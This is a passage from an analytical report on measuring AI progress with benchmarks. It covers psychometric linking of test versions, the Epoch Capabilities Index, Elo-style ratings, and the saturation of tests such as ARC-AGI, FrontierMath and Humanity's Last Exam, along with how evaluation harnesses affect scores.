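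Maintainers often skip linking. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and used to rank them. The second version of its leaderboard was harder than the first, and scores on the two weren't comparable. Both versions included some tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, so an analyst could still link the scores by holding the difficulty of those tasks constant.

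### When shared questions leak or become too easy

Suppose question C was in the new model's training data, and the model solves it 99% of the time instead of 71%. The ability estimated from C is then 6.59, and the average over the three questions rises from 2.90 to 4.13. The estimated difficulty of the new questions rises by the same 1.23 units. Every other model that takes the new version therefore scores 1.23 units too high, even if it has never seen C.

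Linking test versions through shared old questions tends to overstate progress because leaks usually favor newer models, which have had more chances to train on questions that have been public for longer. Choosing questions that the old model failed also tends to overstate progress, unless the maintainer runs the old model on them again.

Taking the median of the three estimates instead of the average would give 2.98, which is close to the right answer. This works only while most of the shared questions are clean. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a more elaborate method for a growing bank of questions. It carries the error of each link into the final scores. It also fits one conversion to all the shared questions together, so the difficulty of individual questions can drift as long as the drifts cancel out. But leaks don't cancel out,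 because they all make questions look easier.

Saturated questions cause a different problem, because they give imprecise estimates of the gap between models. If the old model solves a shared question 98 times in 100 and the new model solves it 99 times, the formula puts them 0.70 units apart, the same gap as in the example, because of one more correct attempt. The standard error of that gap is 1.23, compared with 0.32 for question B, so the maintainer would need about 14 times as many attempts to match question B's precision. The best shared questions are therefore secret ones that both models solve some of the time, and these get scarcer as models improve.

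### Linking through shared models

The alternative is to run the same models on both versions. Schools can rarely do this with pupils, but a language model can take any number of tests without its parameters changing. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) links parts of a benchmark this way. In the example, the maintainer could have run the old model on the new version, where it would have scored about 43%. If the new questions are more recent than both models, neither can have been trained on them. However, developers withdraw old commercial models, and a model that scores zero on the new version can't be used to link the two versions.

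Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked how well scores on two pairs of real tests can be linked using models that took both tests in a pair. One pair was the old and new versions of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Seven models had results on both versions. When one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. Because the revision widened the gaps between models, no single correction can convert old results into new ones.

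Six models had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Their scores on the two tests differed by a roughly constant amount on the Rasch scale, but not in percentage points. MMLU-Pro also has more answer options and requires more reasoning, so it may not measure quite the same ability.

Both links were weak. Costa calculates that they could reliably detect only a stretch of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% stretch would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models. Choosing models from across the whole range of scores would reduce that number.

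### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks through shared models to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its formula treats a whole benchmark much as the Rasch model treats one question. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

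A program estimates the difficulties from the scores, by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. If models that score 90% on one benchmark score only 30% on another, the second must be harder. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they took.

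Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra joined it at the top later that month. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, and Fable 5.2 scored above that trend. Ho and colleagues fitted one straight line to the whole history of scores, but Bogaart and colleagues note that progress has been faster since reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

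The slopes help predict how long a benchmark will last. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. But a model needs only about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they would cover that range in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML. A test with a wide range of difficulty lasts longer, but it has fewer questions at any one level and separates similar models less sharply.

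### How certain the index is at the top

The index still works when one benchmark is saturated, but only if it includes others that the best models haven't mastered. For a model at 174 on the index, the formula predicts a score of 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so that test can no longer help determine where Fable 5.2 falls on the index.

*a benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a model's place on the index from a single score. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath implies 161.6 points, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The post assumes that scores are equally noisy everywhere, though it acknowledges that they are less noisy near the top. Under Epoch AI's assumption about noise, the margin for the 95% score would be about 1.7, still more than twice the 0.75 for the 50% score.

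*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of them were too easy for the model, which made its score more uncertain.

New, very hard benchmarks only partly solve this. When every model scores near zero, researchers can tell that a test is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests. A benchmark helps the index only once some models start to solve it.

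Perfect scores are also a problem. The formula can't produce exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would imply 22. A model's results on other benchmarks limit the effect on its final score, but Tim H (2026) criticizes the index for depending on this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. To limit such problems, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

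Scores also change after publication, because every new result changes the whole fit. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra 166 points, three fewer than its later score, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress at the usual rate. Small leads therefore mean little, and the probabilities Epoch AI now publishes are more useful. In November it gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

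A more basic objection is that one number can't describe a model. Lee put Astra at 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. RLVR can raise the index by improving scores on benchmarks that resemble the checkable training tasks, while other abilities stay the same. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for benchmarks, and the index would then overestimate their models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of these two leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

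*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale of AI capability has units of equal size. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its index, but this equality follows from the assumed shape of the curve. The index is good evidence about which of two models is better when their scores are far apart, but claims that progress has doubled in speed depend much more on the formula.

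### Head-to-head ratings

Ratings from direct contests, such as those in the *SWE-Duel* tournament, do not require a fixed test. The tournament uses the same formula as Elo, the chess rating system, but in different units. In Elo, a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss.

A new model needs only enough contests against a few rated models to get a rating. On AA-3D, a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1,271 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was rated 1,204, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). The 67-point gap means Fable should win about 60% of their contests.

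The ratings show only relative strength. If every model on the leaderboard improved by the same large amount, each would win as often as before and the ratings would not change. A rating of 1,271 could therefore describe very different abilities this year and next year.

Keeping an old model in the contests and fixing its rating would give the scale a reference point. But once a new model is 800 points ahead, it wins 99% of the time, and the old model is as uninformative as a saturated question. The maintainer then has to measure the distance in steps, through models of intermediate strength, and the errors build up. If each step has a standard error of 20 points and the errors are independent, the total over nine steps has a standard error of 60 points.

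Hudson builds Elo ratings from ordinary benchmark scores by counting the higher score on each benchmark as a win. The method can combine benchmarks with very different scales, but it discards the size of the gap, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 30. In Chatbot Arena, users judge the contests by comparing two models' answers to questions they wrote, and those questions change over time. The ratings also measure how useful people find the answers, as Costa points out, so they are a poor guide to whether reasoning has improved.

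### Dated problem windows

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, changes its questions without trying to make them harder. Every problem has a date, so an evaluator can limit a test to problems published after the model's training data ends. Comparing the model's scores on problems from before and after that date also helps to detect contamination, as with the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

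Restricting the dates also shrinks the test. If contests supply 50 suitable problems a month, a three-month window has 150, and a score of 80% on them has a standard error of 3.3 points.

Problem sets from different time windows also differ in difficulty, so their scores need linking too. Suppose an old model, trained before either window, scores 50% on the spring problems and 40% on the autumn ones. The autumn problems are then about 0.41 units harder on the Rasch scale. A new model that scores 70% on the autumn problems would have scored about 78% on the spring ones. The new model's own scores can't provide this link if the spring problems were in its training data.

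Fresh questions restore only part of what a test loses. Esposito and Zhang describe how well a question separates the best models as

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z),$$

where $\theta$ is here the question's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best models and $z$, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. Like the Fisher information, $\phi$ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. A new window brings $z$ down, though not to zero if developers train on similar contest problems. It does nothing about the growing distance between $\theta$ and $c$, because contest organizers set problems for people.

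In Hudson's data, LiveCodeBench separated the best models for longer than HumanEval did. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists LiveCodeBench among its legacy tests, along with AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond.

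## How long deliberately hard tests have lasted

Several groups have built reasoning tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Models have now scored above 50% on all seven tests in the table, and they did so within two years on all but the oldest. The table includes scores up to early December 2026.

| Test | Released | Best score then | Best score now | Months to pass 50% | Are the top models separated? |
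|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Near zero | 98.5% | About 60 | No |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% | 87% | At most 19 | Unclear |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 57%, or 65% with tools | At most 15 | Only partly |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | February 2025 | 44.8% | 74.4% | At most 22 | Unclear |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | 95.8% | About 9 | No |
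| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | June 2025 | Under 10% | 97.6% | At most 12 | Only partly |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 79%, or 100% with an adapted setup | 5 | Yes, on the standard setup |

"At most" means that a model had passed 50% by then, though an earlier one may have done so first.

Tests with low starting scores did not last much longer. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.5% and are now higher than those on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which started at 44.8% a year earlier. Models passed 50% on five of the tests between December 2025 and September 2026, although the release dates of those five span 16 months. General progress in models therefore probably mattered more than the design of any one test.

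### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues intended Humanity's Last Exam to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on it without tools and 64.7% with web search and code.

Scores have hardly moved since. The best result without tools in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* from August is 55.5%, on the text questions only. Claude Fable 5.1 has the best score with tools, 65.0%, in the comparison that accompanied OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September. Scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply over the same months.

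Wrong answer keys are a likely reason, since the audit of the physics questions estimated their noise ceiling at about 57%. Another likely reason is that the leading Claude models of those months were similarly strong. In September the exam's organizers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a corrected edition that also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so that researchers can switch to it once models reach the original's noise ceiling. Corrections tend to raise scores and harder questions tend to lower them, so scores on the two editions will need to be linked before they can be compared.

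Whether the exam separates the best models depends on who runs it. On the leaderboard for Phan and colleagues' exam, the top model scores 54.8% and the next 46.5%, a gap of nearly six standard errors. The five models behind the leader are within 2.2 points of one another, or about 1.5 standard errors. On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the top two models are 0.6 points apart, well within the margin of error.

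### FrontierMath and BIG-Bench Extra Hard

FrontierMath's first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. When the test appeared, every model scored below 2%, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on Tier 4. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, so the problems that take specialists longer were no harder for this model.

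GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on Tier 4. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the tier's 43 problems private, and this score corresponds to solving 40 of them. Fable 5.1 solved 36 and Opus 5 solved 30. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is statistically significant, but its lead over Fable 5.1 is not. A later model can't show a significant lead over Astra on this tier, because that would require Astra to have failed at least six problems and it failed only one.

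OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which is a reason for caution about Astra's score. That access can't explain the benchmark's saturation, because Anthropic's models also score close to 90%.

The scores do not form one continuous series because Epoch AI revised the test in 2026. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new version, released in June, corrects 135 of the original 350 problems and drops another 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

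If a third of the old problems had right answers marked as wrong, a model had to solve three quarters of the remaining problems to score 50%. GPT-5.5's score of about 75% on the corrected Tier 4 would therefore have been about 50% on the old version. The correction can change when a model passed 50%, but it accounts for little of the overall rise, because a score of 10% on the old version would correspond to only about 15% on the new one.

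BIG-Bench Extra Hard, by Kazemi and colleagues, has the fewest published results of these tests. A public list of scores includes only nine models, led by Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model from Google. The strongest commercial models would probably score higher, but a test's record ends when developers stop reporting scores, even if models have not yet exhausted it.

Part of the rise from 44.8% at release to 74.4% could also come from a different method of averaging. The 44.8% is a harmonic mean over the 23 tasks, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A model that scores 90% on 22 tasks and 10% on the last has an ordinary average of 87% but a harmonic mean of 67%.

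### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no knowledge, and people find most of them easy. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

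The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, according to its blog. The new test kept the grids but used puzzles in which several rules interact. o3 scored 3% that May, GPT-5.2 Pro reached 54% in December, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026. In OpenAI's September comparison, five leading models scored between 89.2% and 95.0%. On a test of 120 puzzles, the gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is 1.7 standard errors, about what five equally good models would show by chance.

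A yearly competition provides a check on these scores, because its entries can run offline and are tested on private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in one year, and that four teams passed 85%. Leaks of puzzles to the large AI companies therefore can't be the main reason ARC-AGI-2 became easy.

In March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with unfamiliar turn-based games for ARC-AGI-3. A model gets no instructions and has to discover each game's rules and goal by playing. To set a standard, the foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games, and people were able to solve every one. Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with the people who completed each level, so a person who finishes a game with extra actions also loses points. OpenAI estimates that the average human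 tester would score 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026). Five weeks later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the setup that suited it best, used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The designers had expected models to remain less efficient than people even after learning to finish the games. Instead, models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. This helps explain the jump from 0.4% to 62.7% in four months. It is also a weakness in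 the benchmark, because scores near zero gave almost no sign of how close models were to solving the games.

ARC Prize says the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, are still much simpler than the real world. For the next version, it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself. Both would probably be harder for a program to grade.

Models passed 50% on the three versions in December 2024, December 2025 and September 2026, so the first redesign delayed that score by about 12 months and the second by about nine. These dates are more informative than the time from each version's release to a 50% score, which fell from about 60 months to nine and then five, because the first version came out years before any model could seriously attempt the puzzles.

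### The setup and the model

ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, or harness, is the same for every company's model. The model sees its past moves and any notes it wrote, but the harness deletes its private reasoning after each action. When the record grows past 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it, as the company's own products do. ARC Prize later tested Astra in a similar way.

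| Model and games | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 points |
| GPT-6 Astra, unpublished games | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, unpublished games | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |

Astra's figures are for its highest reasoning effort. At a lower effort it reached 99.9% with the adapted setup, the score that OpenAI advertised.

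Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score more than changing the setup did. On the unpublished games with the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 55 points higher. OpenAI's launch table lists Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, but about 37 points of that 92-point gap come from the setup.

Among models released at about the same time, the setup affects the score more than the choice of model does. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. That is nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70%, but changing Astra's setup raises its score by 30 points, to 100%. Comparing Fable's 79% with Astra's 100% therefore gives the wrong order for the standard setup.

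No fixed correction can convert scores on the standard setup into scores on the adapted one, because the benefit depends on the model. The adapted setup recovered 29% of the points Sol had missed and 96% of those Astra had missed. It also made Astra's score depend far less on reasoning effort. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, doing better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with low effort. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort level, and each run cost less.

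OpenAI argues that a benchmark should use the settings that customers use. ARC Prize says a common setup is fairer, and repeated this in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both positions are reasonable, but the two setups measure different things. The standard setup partly tests how well a model writes notes to itself, a skill that still separates the best models. When its reasoning was kept, OpenAI's best model exhausted ARC-AGI-3 after five months. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, and any claim about how long the test lasted needs the same label.

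### What Artificial Analysis has replaced

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index and removes those that are no longer useful. Its changes to the index in 2026 show how quickly one evaluator needed new tests.

| Index version | Date | Tests removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench |
| 4.1 | June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom |
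| 4.2 | Early September | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | Later in September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Bench Banking |
| 5.0 | By November | Others now on the legacy list, including Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and SciCode |

Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and τ³-Bench Banking, a customer service test, entered the index in June as harder successors and lasted about three months. Artificial Analysis now lists 14 legacy tests. Several have successors with nearly the same name, such as HLE-Diamond and CritPt v2. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, of which the index uses only the 40 hardest.

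Tests are sometimes removed from an index for reasons other than saturation. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions precisely, because it no longer distinguished the best models well enough. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave saturation as the reason for dropping GPQA Diamond. When it announced version 4.3 of its index, it cited saturation but also said it wanted more realistic tasks and more private questions, which developers can't train on directly. Private tests or answers made up about 20% of the index in version 4.1 and 60% in version 5.0. Humanity's Last Exam was removed while the best model still missed over 40% of its questions.

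Replacing tests makes room for improvement. The best score fell from 73 to 50 with version 4.0, according to The Decoder. Replacing tests can also change the ranking. On version 4.1.1, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2, behind three Claude models, the best of which, Fable 5.1, scored 65.7. On version 4.3, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53. The models were the same, so the gap closed mostly because the tests changed.

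Frequently replacing tests also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. The environmental organization Globaia had used the index for a chart of progress since 2023, but version 5 included new scores only for the newest models, so Globaia switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which links old and new tests.

### Automatically hardened tests have almost no history

People wrote or redesigned the problems in all seven tests in the first table, so these tests don't show whether automation can keep pace. Direct evidence would be scores on a test that a program made harder, from models that appeared a year later. The studies of model-written problems described earlier don't provide this, because *BenchEvolver*, *MorphoBench*, *CoDA-Bench* and *MetaBench-Harness* each compare models from one period. They show that a program can make a test that current models fail, which is much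 easier than making one that lasts.

*BenchEvolver* comes closest to measuring how long a hard test lasts, because it also gave GPT-5.5 the problems selected to be hard for GPT-5.4. But the two models are too close in age for the results to reveal much about durability. *SWE-Duel* tested successive versions of one model, but on writing new tasks rather than solving the same old ones.

This is the main gap in the evidence on keeping pace, and a fairly cheap experiment could fill much of it. Researchers could freeze three sets of problems: automatically hardened problems, the seed problems they were made from, and new human-written problems on which models initially score the same as on the hardened ones. They could then run each new generation of models on all three sets with the same harness, without writing any more problems. If the hardened problems became easy sooner than the human-written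 ones, their difficulty was probably narrower and easier to overcome through training.

### Are test lifetimes shrinking?

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, treat it as an open question whether tests are becoming obsolete almost as quickly as models improve. They accept that the field keeps replacing tests, but decline to estimate how long a typical test lasts. The study of 60 benchmarks doesn't settle the question either, since it records which tests were saturated at one time and not how long each took. Still, the score histories make such rapid obsolescence easy to believe, and it is a common view, stated in VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

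Their caution is justified, because averaging the lifetimes of only the tests that have fallen out of use will show a decline even when nothing has changed. Suppose every test lasts between one and five years, with all durations equally likely. All tests from six years ago have fallen out of use, after three years on average. Among tests from two years ago, only those that lasted less than two years have fallen out of use, after 1.5 years on average. Lifetimes seem to have halved only because the longer-lasting new tests are still in use and so aren't counted.

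Ulurmak and Kurban say a proper measurement requires a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated score histories and estimates of uncertainty. They cite a review that found only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A test's life could be defined by the rule for retiring a test that has to detect three-point gaps. It would end on the first date when the test lacked either the precision or the room above the best score that the rule requires. Passing 50%, the milestone in the first table, is easier to date but less meaningful, because Humanity's Last Exam may have little room left at 57%, while another test may still separate models well at 80%.

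The score histories would have to use one harness and one budget, or ARC-AGI-3 would have two different lifetimes. They would also have to continue after developers lose interest, and either restart or be linked to the earlier scores when a maintainer corrects errors in a test's problems, as with FrontierMath. The sample should include every test released in a given period, because developers probably trained most for the tests that became famous.

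Tests that are still useful belong in the analysis too. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can count such a test as having lasted at least as long as its present age. If lifetimes vary as widely as in the simplest survival model, the exponential, the comparison of average lifetimes in two periods has a standard error, on a logarithmic scale, of

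$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d_1} + \frac{1}{d_2}},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of tests from each period that have died. For an 80% chance of detecting that lifetimes have halved, the standard error must be at most $\ln 2 / 2.80 = 0.25$. That takes about 33 dead tests from each period, far more than the handful of well-known histories on which the claim now rests.
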